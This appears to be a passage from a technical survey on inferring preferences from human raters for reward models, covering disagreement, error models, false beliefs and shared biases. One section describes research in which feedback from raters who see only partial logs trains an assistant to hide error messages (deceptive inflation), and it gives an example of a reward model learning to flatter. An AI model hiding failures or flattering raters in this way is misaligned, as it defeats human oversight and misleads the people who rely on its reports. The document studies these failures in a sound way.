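Repeated items provide the most direct evidence. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two raters disagree about a pair with how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. When 60% of labels favour response 1, two random raters disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the reason. If everyone has a firm view, nobody changes their choice on a repeat, so the gap between the two rates is 48 points. If everyone has the same weak preference and chooses response 1 with a probability of 0.6, raters also disagree with themselves 48% of the time, so the gap is zero.

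Raters who see no difference but have to choose will also look noisy when they repeat a comparison. Adding a "no preference" option identifies them. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both the repeats and this option to separate firm disagreement, weak preferences and indifference.

Estimating the gap for a single pair takes many labels. The simulation, the paper's only test of the method, used 512 single labels and up to 64 repeats for each pair. MultiPref has only four labels per pair, so a developer would have to average over many pairs of the same kind. The gap also measures only how steady the disagreement is, and a rater who misreads the instructions can be perfectly steady, as the section on data collection explained.

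Another clue is whether the disagreements fall on particular kinds of item. Suppose the five raters from the first example agree on 80% of pairs and split three to two on the rest, with the same two dissenting each time. A one-answer model that sides with the majority gives the two dissenters a reliability of 0.8. If their errors were independent, both would disagree with the majority on only 4% of pairs, but they do so on 20%. This suggests that the disagreement has a common cause, which the developer can look for by reading the disputed pairs. If the pairs all compare a long answer with a short one, a difference in taste is a likely explanation. If they are all about medicine, the dissenters may lack medical knowledge, or may be the only raters who have it.

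This check fails when a rater's errors are concentrated on particular kinds of comments, as disagreements from preference can be. The rater in Chew and colleagues who regularly missed sarcasm would disagree with other raters on the same comments as someone who thinks sarcasm is harmless. Difficult items can also lead careful raters to make the same mistake. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to ask the raters for their reasons and whether they stand by their labels.

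Disagreement that persists as more people judge an item is weaker evidence of a real difference in preference than it seems. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites such persistence, in judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, as a reason to doubt that disagreement is only noise. But if independent mistakes split raters 60 to 40 between two options, the split would also stay near 60 to 40 with a thousand raters.

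### Choosing between one answer and many

Even if a developer knew the cause of every disagreement, they would still have to decide what the assistant should do about it. Pooling the labels does not avoid this decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences contains a rule for making a collective decision. In practice, a developer who never considers the matter adopts the Borda count or the Copeland rule.

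The case for giving everyone the same answer is strongest when a mistake could hurt someone. An assistant that followed a rater's steady preference for the ten-day figure could make that person ill. Pooling labels also helps because most people judge too few items to fit a separate reward function for each person. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised assistants may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

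The case for modelling several sets of preferences is strongest when raters do not disagree about facts. A single reward then gives the minority an assistant designed for other people, even though nobody has shown that the minority was wrong. The loss can be large, as it is for the students who need the Pell Grant.

Even if we keep preferences separate, we still have to decide how to combine them when everyone must receive the same response. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. The average of 4.0 in the earlier example also depends on judging that one person's 10 counts for ten times another person's 1, which neither person's choices can confirm. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences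 could be dangerous.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends deciding how to treat disagreement task by task, according to how much the judgements depend on personal beliefs. The leftovers pair suggests dividing the judgements within a task too, because a single comparison of the two responses mixes a question of fact with one of taste. If raters judged accuracy and length separately, the developer could treat the storage time as having one correct answer and let users differ over how much explanation they want.

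## Inferring preferences from raters who lack knowledge or act inconsistently

Asking about accuracy separately helps only if raters can tell which response is accurate. A rater who wants the correct storage time, but believes that leftovers keep for ten days, will choose the wrong answer every time. To work out what such a rater wants, a developer needs an error model, an assumed rule for how a person's preferences and beliefs turn into choices, including mistaken ones. The Bradley-Terry rule is a simple error model in which every mistake is random. More detailed error models also include predictable mistakes.

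### Why more labels do not fix a systematic error

Under the logistic rule, a rater with a positive β chooses the better response more than half the time, so enough labels will show which response is better. A systematic error can make a rater choose the worse response most of the time. More labels then only make the wrong estimate more precise, as they do with a shared bias.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose this person accepts a cigarette on 19 of 20 occasions. The logistic rule converts this into a reward advantage of ln 19, or about 2.9, for smoking, and predicts the person's next choice well. A model that includes temptation could make the same prediction while assigning a higher reward to not smoking. Developers usually judge a reward model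 by how well it predicts choices, and that test can't distinguish these two explanations.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues modelled agents who plan several steps ahead. Each agent chooses by the softmax rule:

P(action a) = e^(α × EU(a)) / Σ_b e^(α × EU(b))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum is over all available actions. For two actions, the formula reduces to σ(α × (EU₁ − EU₂)). This is the rule for individual raters with α in place of β, so a larger α means less noise. The systematic errors come from how the agent calculates expected utility.

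One source of error is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d days counts for only 1 / (1 + kd) of its value, where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they count as 3.2 and 3.4, and the person prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches to the $100. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

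People also differ in whether they foresee their own switches. A naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent knows its future self will be impatient again. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walk to lunch. Two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2, sell the same donuts. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, while D2 is on the direct route to a vegetarian cafe. A longer route to the cafe avoids D2.

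In this invented example, a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 24, and k is 1 per step. D1 is 4 steps away, D2 is 5, and the cafe is 7 by the direct route or 9 by the longer one.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 | |
| Donut at D2 | 10 / 6 = 1.7 | 10 |
| Cafe, direct route | 24 / 8 = 3.0 | 24 / 3 = 8 |
| Cafe, longer route | 24 / 10 = 2.4 | |

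Alice, the naive agent, sets out for the cafe by the direct route because its value at the start, 3.0, is the highest. At the door of D2, the donut is worth 10 to her and the cafe 8, so she goes in. Beth, the sophisticated agent, foresees that the direct route would end in a donut at D2, worth only 1.7 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route and reaches the cafe.

The second source of error is false belief. Evans and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, such as a noodle shop being open. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem when it observes something new, and uses them to calculate expected utility. An agent that is confident a closed shop is open will walk towards it, even if it plans rationally.

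### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

To work backwards from actions to preferences, Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five quantities: its utilities, its initial beliefs, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its impatience k and its noise parameter α. They write θ for a complete set of these and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

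Their program goes through a grid of possible values for θ, each a combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. For each combination, it calculates the probability that an agent with those values would have taken the observed actions and multiplies this by the prior probability, which is uniform for every quantity. Because the resulting probabilities are for whole combinations, an observation can support a preference only when it is paired with a particular bias or belief.

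Alice's liking for donuts doesn't explain why she ate at D2, since D1 was closer. If the two branches are equally good and she knows about both, either she acts very noisily or she is naive. If she is naive and noise is negligible, the cafe must have been attractive enough for her to set out, but not enough for her to resist the donut. With the distances above and k = 1, the cafe's value must be between 16 and 30. With k = 0.5 it must be between 15 and 20, and with k = 0.1 no value fits. Her route is therefore evidence about her impatience as well as her tastes.

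Beth's route has more possible explanations when the noodle shop is closed and the analyst doesn't know what she believed. She may have been avoiding temptation, acting noisily, or heading for the noodle shop because she thought it was open. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if the analyst is confident she thought the shop was open, but it gives no information about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

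Evans and colleagues then gave the program three episodes in which the same agent chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent got there by Beth's longer route, which someone who simply liked donuts would have had little reason to take. A preference for the cafe, combined with giving in to temptation, could explain all three episodes. The 0.59 estimate is only slightly above even odds, and it rises as the prior probability of high noise falls.

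To check whether these inferences were plausible, the researchers asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, they told 120 subjects that the agent knew all the relevant facts and showed them two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. The subjects then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's.

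In the second experiment, subjects saw no earlier episodes and did not know what the agent believed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's in which the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories, and the people and the model agreed on the top three. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over time inconsistency. Time inconsistency fits the routes only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

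In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the cafe. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 points, but the usual margin would be about 14 points if each person gave one answer, so the result is compatible with people guessing. All three experiments also compare the model with people's intuitions about fictional agents, who have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

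### A rater who believes a false claim

The same reasoning applies to a rater who compares two responses. Suppose one response makes a claim that is false, but the rater is 80% sure that it is true. The rater values a true answer at 1 and a false one at −1. The other response is a safe answer, cautious and less informative, which the rater values at 0.3. The expected value of the response with the false claim is

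0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

This is higher than 0.3, so the false answer wins. With β = 1, the rater chooses it 57% of the time.

A standard reward model doesn't represent the rater's beliefs, so it treats the choice as a judgment of what the response actually contains. It learns that a false answer is worth 0.3 more than a safe one, although the rater values it at 1.3 less. An informed rater with the same values would choose the false answer only 21% of the time. Training amplifies the mistake. At the penalty strength of 0.5 used in the first section, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 1.8, whereas the correct value of −1.3 would divide them by about 13.

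An error model that includes the belief can recover the correct value, but it needs more information. Suppose the developer has also collected labels on claims that the rater knows to be true, and these show that the rater values a true answer at 0.7 more than a safe one. If x is the value of a false answer compared with a safe one, the rater's choice on the disputed pair implies

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × x = 0.3, so x = −1.3

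The developer can now use the label of a rater who chose a false answer to penalise such answers. The calculation assumes that the rater values truth and safe answers equally on every topic. It also relies on the 80% figure, and the result changes greatly if that figure is wrong.

| Assumed confidence that the claim is true | Inferred value of a false answer compared with a safe one |
|---|---|
| 90% | −3.3 |
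| 80% | −1.3 |
| 70% | −0.6 |
| 50% | −0.1 |
| 40% | +0.03 |
| 0% | +0.3 |

The last row is the standard reward model, which in effect assumes that the rater knew the claim was false and chose it anyway. Every row predicts that the rater will choose the false answer 57% of the time, so more labels on this pair can't show which row is right.

The estimate would be imprecise even if the developer knew the rater's confidence exactly, because the calculation divides by 0.2, the probability the rater gives to the claim being false. With 1,000 labels for each of the two comparisons, the standard error of x would be about 0.4. If the rater were 95% sure, the developer would have to divide by 0.05, and if the rater were completely certain, the labels would contain no information about how much the rater dislikes false answers.

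Developers can learn a rater's belief by asking how sure they are of each claim before they choose. The calculation works even if that confidence is unjustified, as long as the rater reports it honestly. The reports can also be used to test the error model. At a confidence of q, this rater's preference for the uncertain answer over the safe one is 2q − 1.3, so they should favour it only when they are more than 65% sure. At 50% they should choose it 43% of the time. If the rater's choices don't follow this pattern, the error model is wrong. To apply the correction, the developer also needs an independent way to find out which claims are false.

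Raters can also act inconsistently over time. Suppose a flattering reply is worth 2 to a rater immediately, while frank criticism of their work is worth 6 a week later. If the rater discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by 1 plus the delay in days, the criticism counts as 6 / 8 = 0.75 today, so the rater prefers flattery. If both replies were to arrive in 30 days, the flattery would count as 0.06 and the criticism as 0.16, so the rater would prefer the criticism. A reward model trained on immediate choices would learn to flatter. The developer could instead ask raters which reply they would want to receive next month, although discounting would still affect the answers slightly.

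### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater's belief matters most when an assistant does work that the rater can't watch. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed raters who see only a record of the assistant's actions, such as a log. They assume that the rater forms a probability for each thing that could have happened and compares the two records by their expected value:

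P(record 1 preferred to record 2) = σ(β × (expected value given record 1 − expected value given record 2))

In one example, an assistant installs software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, either the assistant never attempted it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate this log above one with an error message, so training on such labels favours hiding errors. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If a suspicious rater assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, training favours a long, detailed log, although the rater would rather not read it.

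Lang and colleagues define these as two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the assistant's results look better to the rater than the best possible assistant's, and the rater overestimates them by more, on average, than the best possible assistant's. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. In overjustification, the assistant gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Suppose the record is fully determined by what happened, and the truly best assistant is not also best according to the feedback. They prove that an assistant that is best according to the feedback but not in reality must then show at least one of these failures.

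The failures occur because the rater's beliefs don't match how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would overestimate some results and underestimate others by amounts that cancel on average. But training changes the assistant's behaviour, so beliefs that were accurate at the start could become wrong.

Knowing the rater's beliefs helps but isn't always enough to infer their preferences. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose a rater who considers both possibilities equally likely gives this log an expected value of 5. Installing without the command and with it could then be worth 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or −100 and 110. No number of comparisons between logs would show which pair is right, and a reward model that learned the last pair would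 strongly encourage hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of the two installation problems, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never produced the best action. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three versions and failed in the fourth, where the labels left the rewards undetermined. The labels also left the rewards undetermined in one of the three successes, which the researchers attribute to luck. The problems involve only a handful of possible actions, so the experiment shows only that the correction can work when the developer knows what the rater believes.

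In a realistic task, nobody could write down the probability a rater assigns to every possible course of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead describe a rater's beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. The rater's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, weighted by how much they value each one. The developer works out these values from the scores and applies them to the features that are actually present.

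The first example is a child who scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Each score gives one equation, so four suitable stories determine how much the child likes or dislikes each feature. The child likes non-linear stories (+2) and scary ones (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

In the second example, a rater scores several pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, their scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward model that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the scores perfectly. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater does notice solves the problem. Suppose the rater gives this piece −4 and gives the otherwise identical piece with the unnoticed vulnerability +1. The vulnerability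 is then worth −5, so the corrected score for the piece where the rater missed it is 1 − 5 = −4.

When developers collect labels, raters must therefore sometimes see and recognise each kind of fault that matters, but they don't have to catch every fault. The developer must also know which faults the raters noticed and which were really there.

Lang and Forré show that the developer's model of the rater can be broader than the true model, as long as it can represent every combination of preferences and feedback that the true model allows and the scores still determine the rater's preferences. They suggest building such a model from two versions of a large AI model, one representing what is present in a response and the other what the rater believes is present. The developer would fit the reward to the second version's internal features and then apply it to the first's. To make the second version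 share the rater's blind spots, they suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, training it further or using an earlier, less capable copy.

They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. A large model can imitate a person's mistakes in its output while its internal features still reflect the truth, which would defeat the purpose. When raters lack information that no amount of skill would let them work out, a simpler option is to train the reward model on only what the raters saw, so that it doesn't link their approval to details hidden from them.

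*RLHS* (2025) argues that human feedback misleads training whenever raters are very uncertain about what happened or what will follow. A rater can read every word of the leftovers answer and still not foresee that following it could make someone ill. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with missing information on the learner's side. A reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish two histories that end in the same way, so the paper's learner uses the whole history to estimate the hidden state and bases the reward on that estimate. The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, not from the rater, so it would not correct a rater's false belief.

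### When the error model is wrong

Any of these corrections can do harm if it assumes the wrong kind of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew which systematic error a simulated person made with learners that always assumed random error. Assuming random error made the inferred rewards less accurate, and this mattered much more than which error the person made. In one case, a short-sighted agent took a small nearby reward because it did not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner that assumed random error inferred that the smaller reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one.

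It is less clear how far a slightly wrong model can mislead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the inference of rewards from behaviour mathematically and conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also proved a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the person's true behaviour is almost identical to the model. The proof uses a case where the two differ only at the exact actions in the data, which the researchers note is unlikely with real people.

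Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a smooth, single-peaked function of the reward, with a curvature of at least c. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The model error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two are identical. A more accurate error model therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward, but the limit can still be loose. In the false-claim example, the value of a false answer affects the rater's choice with a weight of only 0.2. The curvature depends on the square of that weight, so at the same choice probability the limit is 25 times looser than for a rater who recognises the claim as false.

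Hong and colleagues also tested how errors in the model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly. In all these cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

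They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect flying would misjudge where they were trying to land. The estimate of the landing site improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation into the learner's assumed model of the players.

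This evidence is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and the better models also relied partly on imitating the players directly. A developer can imitate raters' choices too, but that doesn't separate what raters believe from what they want. Lang and colleagues also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided that the labels would determine the rewards if the beliefs were known exactly. The errors in the assumed beliefs may have to be very small, since in the false-claim example a 10-point error in the assumed confidence changes the answer from −1.3 to −3.3 or −0.6.

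These guarantees show that a better error model leads to better estimates of preferences, but a developer can't use them to judge how good the current error model is. Checking how well it predicts raters' choices isn't enough either, because every row of the confidence table predicts the same choices. Without further assumptions, a developer can't infer both a person's values and their error model from behaviour, as a later section explains.

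## Why an error that all raters share does not show in their labels

Rater models measure each person against the consensus answer. If something misleads every rater about a pair, the consensus answer is wrong, but the raters agree with each other as much as on any other pair.

### Two worlds with the same labels

A rater model receives a table showing which rater gave which label to which pair. Suppose that each possible table is as probable in one world as in another. Any method that uses only the table would then give each result equally often in both worlds, so its results can't show which world the developer is in.

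Two such worlds are easy to construct. In the accurate world, the consensus answer is always true. In the misled world, it is true for 80% of pairs and false for the other 20%, where a feature such as length makes the worse response look better to everyone. In both worlds, A, B and C choose the consensus answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, whether or not it is true, and they depart from it independently.

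If c is the consensus answer to a pair and y_j is rater j's label, the probability of the labels is

P(labels) = Σ_c P(c) × Π_j P(y_j | c) × [P(c is true) + P(c is false)]

The bracket is 1 + 0 in the accurate world and 0.8 + 0.2 in the misled world. Both sums equal 1, so the labels are equally probable whether or not the consensus answer is true.

The agreement rates are therefore the same in both worlds, and so are the reliabilities that the model derives from them. In the misled world, however, A is right about the better response only 74% of the time:

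0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.74

The second term covers the pairs where the consensus answer is wrong and A disagrees with it. The same calculation gives true accuracies of 0.62 for B and 0.56 for C.

The model's confidence is wrong by a similar amount. If it gives its answer a probability of q, the answer is true in the misled world with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which equals 0.2 + 0.6q. As before, the model always chooses A.

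| Who agrees | Share of pairs in both worlds | Model's confidence in A's choice | How often A's choice is true in the misled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 39% | 97% | 78% |
| A and B, against C | 27% | 93% | 76% |
| A and C, against B | 19% | 85% | 71% |
| B and C, against A | 15% | 72% | 63% |

Out of 1,000 pairs, the raters are unanimous on 390. Based on the model's confidence, about 12 of these answers should be false, but in the misled world about 85 are. A training method that gives the most weight to unanimous comparisons, as Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization does, would give these 85 false answers its highest weight.

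Hiring more raters removes the noise but not the 20% error that the raters share. With three raters as reliable as B, a majority vote finds the consensus answer 78% of the time and the true answer 67% of the time. With 25 such raters, the figures are 98% and 79%, and with 101 they are almost 100% and 80%. Ibrahim and colleagues report a theorem that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of raters grows, if the raters' confusion matrices are known and the model is right. In the misled world, this holds for errors about the consensus answer, but the error rate against the truth never falls below 20%.

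The misled world breaks the assumption of conditional independence, because length misleads A and B on the same pairs. If raters with accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 made independent errors, they would agree on only 56% of pairs, but the developer observes 66%. The developer can't run this check, because the true accuracies are unknown. The errors are independent once the consensus answer is fixed, so the model can still fit the labels perfectly.

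The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the two worlds. Raters might be less sure about the pairs where length misleads them, and so agree less on those pairs. A model that allows for difficulty would then estimate that those pairs are harder, but it would estimate the same thing if the responses in them were closer in quality. Any pattern of labels that misled raters could produce could also come from raters who tend to choose the better response.

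The usual assumption that raters beat chance on average rules out little. In this example, it only requires the consensus answer to be wrong on fewer than half the pairs, so the labels are compatible with an error rate of 0%, 20% or 45%. Predicting a hidden label from the others doesn't help either, because the predictions match the hidden labels equally often whether or not the raters share an error.

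### What scores show about a shared bonus

A shared bias enters the consensus in the same way when raters give scores. Suppose that A, D and E score a short response and a long one, and that the developer has already adjusted for each rater's offset and slope. The short response deserves 70 and the long one 60, but each rater gives the long one a bonus for its length.

| Rater | Short response | Long response | Actual bonus for length | Bonus the software reports |
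|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | +12 | −3 |
| D | 70 | 75 | +15 | 0 |
| E | 70 | 78 | +18 | +3 |

A model that gives each response a quality and each rater a bonus for long responses can fit these scores in many ways. Adding 15 to the quality of every long response and subtracting 15 from every rater's bonus leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Fitting software picks one solution by the convention that the bonuses average zero. It therefore reports a quality of 75 for the long response, which now ranks above the short one.

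The software's figures measure only how raters differ from the average of their pool. Rater A therefore appears to be biased against long responses, although A overrates them by 12 points. A developer who corrected for this apparent bias would add 3 points to A's score for the long response and move it further from the correct score of 60. All three raters would then agree at 75, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the correction worked.

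The zero-average convention does no harm when the bias applies equally to every response. If all the raters are 10 points too generous, the software adds 10 to the common level and the ranking stays the same. If all the raters give extra points for length, the ranking changes because only some responses receive those points.

A shared bias towards the response on the left of the screen can also change the ranking, but randomising the order reveals it, because a response's position doesn't affect its quality. A shared bias towards longer responses can't be detected this way, because making a response longer changes its content and sometimes improves it.

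### Bias that only some raters share

The two-worlds argument applies to a bias that affects all raters equally. If a bias affects only some raters, their errors coincide more often than the model predicts, and the developer can detect this.

Suppose that four raters, W, X, Y and Z, each choose the response that looks better to them 80% of the time. Length does not influence W and X, but it makes the worse response look better to Y and Z on the same 20% of pairs. W and X then agree with each other on 68% of pairs, as do Y and Z, but either of the first two agrees with either of the last two on only 61%.

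No set of four reliabilities can produce these rates. Under the agreement formula, 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 is the product of two raters' u values, where u = 2p − 1 for a rater with reliability p. The result for W and X times the result for Y and Z must therefore equal the result for W and Y times the result for X and Z, because both are the product of all four u values. Here the first product is 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 and the second is 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.05. With 1,000 pairs judged by all four raters, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 1.5 points, so a 7-point gap between rates would stand out.

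The labels show that the pool contains two groups, but not which group is misled by length. If length misled W and X instead of Y and Z, all six agreement rates would be the same. They would also be the same if a different feature misled each group, each on its own random 11% of pairs. If Y and Z were in a pool with ten other people like them, a majority vote would repeat their error.

Scores have the same limit. The differences between −3, 0 and +3 in the earlier table show that length affects A, D and E to different degrees, but not whether the amount common to all three is 15, 0 or −15. We could work out the common amount if we knew that one particular rater ignores length, but we can't learn that from the scores.

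If every group of raters misreads the instructions in the same way, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative", the mistake creates no differences between groups, so the comparison that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest does not reveal it.

### Whether a richer model of noise would help

Models that represent correlated errors improve on Dawid and Skene's simpler model when some raters share a bias. To help with a bias that all raters share, they need an assumption about which hidden quantity is the true answer.

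One model, described by Ibrahim and colleagues, sorts raters into groups, each with its own hidden answer to an item. Raters depart from their group's answer independently of one another, and the groups depart from the true answer independently of one another. To fit the model, researchers use correlations between labels to find the groups, estimate each group's answer, and then combine those answers. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this method recovered more of the correct answers than methods that ignored the groups.

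That simulation met the model's assumption that the groups err independently. If length misleads all four groups, the last step recovers the answer they share, and the two-worlds argument applies to groups as it did to individuals. The last step also needs at least three informative groups, as the basic model needs three informative raters, so it could not resolve the disagreement between W and X on one side and Y and Z on the other.

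Another approach, *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), uses the items as well as the labels. The paper gives the example of medical images labelled by 5 experts from one hospital, 50 from a second and 5 from a third. At each hospital, the junior doctors learned from the same senior colleague and make similar mistakes, so a majority vote mostly reproduces the second hospital's habits. The method trains two predictors together, a classifier that sees only the image and a weighted combination that sees only the labels. Training rewards the two for agreeing about the same image and penalises agreement between predictions for different images, so they can't succeed by giving the same answer every time.

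The method finds what the images and the labels have in common. This is the true diagnosis if the labels depend on the image only through the diagnosis. The proof also requires that some experts make independent errors and provide all the useful information in the labels. Nobody needs to identify these experts in advance. Under these conditions, the method tolerates any pattern of copying among the other experts.

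Raters who all favour long responses violate the condition that labels depend on content only through the truth. A classifier can easily learn to recognise length, and length predicts the labels, so the classifier and the combined labels would both favour the longer response. If the raters are misled, the consensus answer meets the researchers' conditions at least as well as the true one. Seeing the responses as well as the labels therefore isn't enough for the developer to tell whether raters choose long responses for good reasons.

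*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models shared bias explicitly in panels of 11 to 20 language models acting as judges. It treats each judge's score as depending on the response's quality, on hidden confounders such as length that influence several judges, and on direct links between particular judges. It then uses the way the scores vary together to separate the links between a few judges from the broad factors that many share.

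The method then has to identify which factor is quality. Its main rule is to choose the strongest factor, which assumes that quality causes more shared variation among the judges than any bias does. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to accuracy, the rule selects length. Zhao and colleagues also suggest choosing a factor that influences all the judges to a similar degree, or checking against a small set of responses that people have scored. The first alternative can also select a bias if all the judges share it, and the second relies on outside information.

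Their theorem shows why the rule is necessary. It guarantees that the method can recover the factors up to their sign and order, so it doesn't identify which factor is which. It also requires the factors to be independent and of different strengths, and the judges' weights on any two factors to be orthogonal. For quality and length, this means that each judge's weight on quality times that judge's weight on length must sum to zero across judges. If every judge favours both quality and length, all the products are positive and can't sum to zero. The theorem tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but a bias in the same direction in every judge may be a large one.

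On six datasets of scores, CARE had a lower error than every other method tested. On one of them, its error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote and about 8% lower than that of the best alternative. On SHP, a preference dataset, one version of CARE was right only 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority vote and 70% for the other version. The answers supplied with the dataset were needed to tell which version to trust, because the judges' scores could not show this.

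Another test used responses with a fake citation added. CARE's scores changed by a mean of 0.23 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.33 when the judges' scores were simply averaged, so CARE reduced the judges' bias without removing it. The tests also can't show how CARE would handle a bias that people share, because in several of the datasets, including one of choices by Chatbot Arena users, people's judgements serve as the correct answers. If those people overrated long responses, a method that did the same would score better.

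### Checking the same label again

Many developers check a doubtful label by asking another person or model to review it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when the reviewers share a bias. Their model has two hidden facts about a label, whether it is correct and whether a shared bias is active. A reviewer passes the label with probability

σ(w + d) if it is correct and the bias is active, and σ(−w + d) if it is incorrect and the bias is active

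where w is the strength of the reviewer's honest judgement and d is the push that the bias gives towards passing. Without the bias, d drops out. With w = 1 and d = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

| | No shared bias | Shared bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 73% | 95% |
| Label incorrect | 27% | 73% |

Suppose that the label is incorrect, the bias is active, and 7 of 10 reviewers pass the label. A developer who ignores the bias multiplies the odds that the label is correct by e (about 2.7) for each pass and divides them by e for each fail. Starting from even odds, the developer ends up 98% sure that the incorrect label is correct. Yang and colleagues prove that, whenever d is greater than w, this confidence approaches 100% as the reviews continue.

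A developer who allows for the bias avoids false certainty but can't reach the truth by this route. A correct label without bias and an incorrect label with bias both pass 73% of the time, so no number of reviews changes the odds between them. Suppose the developer starts out 70% sure that the label is correct and gives the bias a 30% chance of being active. Enough reviews will rule out the two explanations that predict pass rates of 95% and 27%. The probability that the label is correct then settles at

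(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

This exact tie arises only when d = 2w. With d = 1.5, the incorrect label would pass 62% of the time, and about a hundred reviews would usually distinguish it from a correct label that passes 73% of the time. But this test works only if the developer already knows w and d. If w is unknown, a pass rate of 62% could also come from a correct label on a harder pair, where honest judgement is weaker.

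There is also a proof that asking for a fresh label can help where another review can't, but only if the ratio of bias to accuracy differs between the two tasks. For example, suppose that w is 1.5 for a fresh label and the bias pushes by 1. The new label then agrees with the old one 82% of the time if the old one is correct and the bias is inactive, and 38% of the time if the old one is incorrect and the bias is active. If the bias pushed by 3, both figures would be 82% and the fresh label would not help distinguish the two explanations.

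These theorems assume that there are only two possible labels, that a bias stays on or off throughout the checks on one label, and that judgements are independent given whether the label is correct and whether the bias is on. They also assume that the developer knows the model's parameters. This last assumption is the hardest to meet, because learning how strongly a bias affects reviewers requires some cases where the correct label is known.

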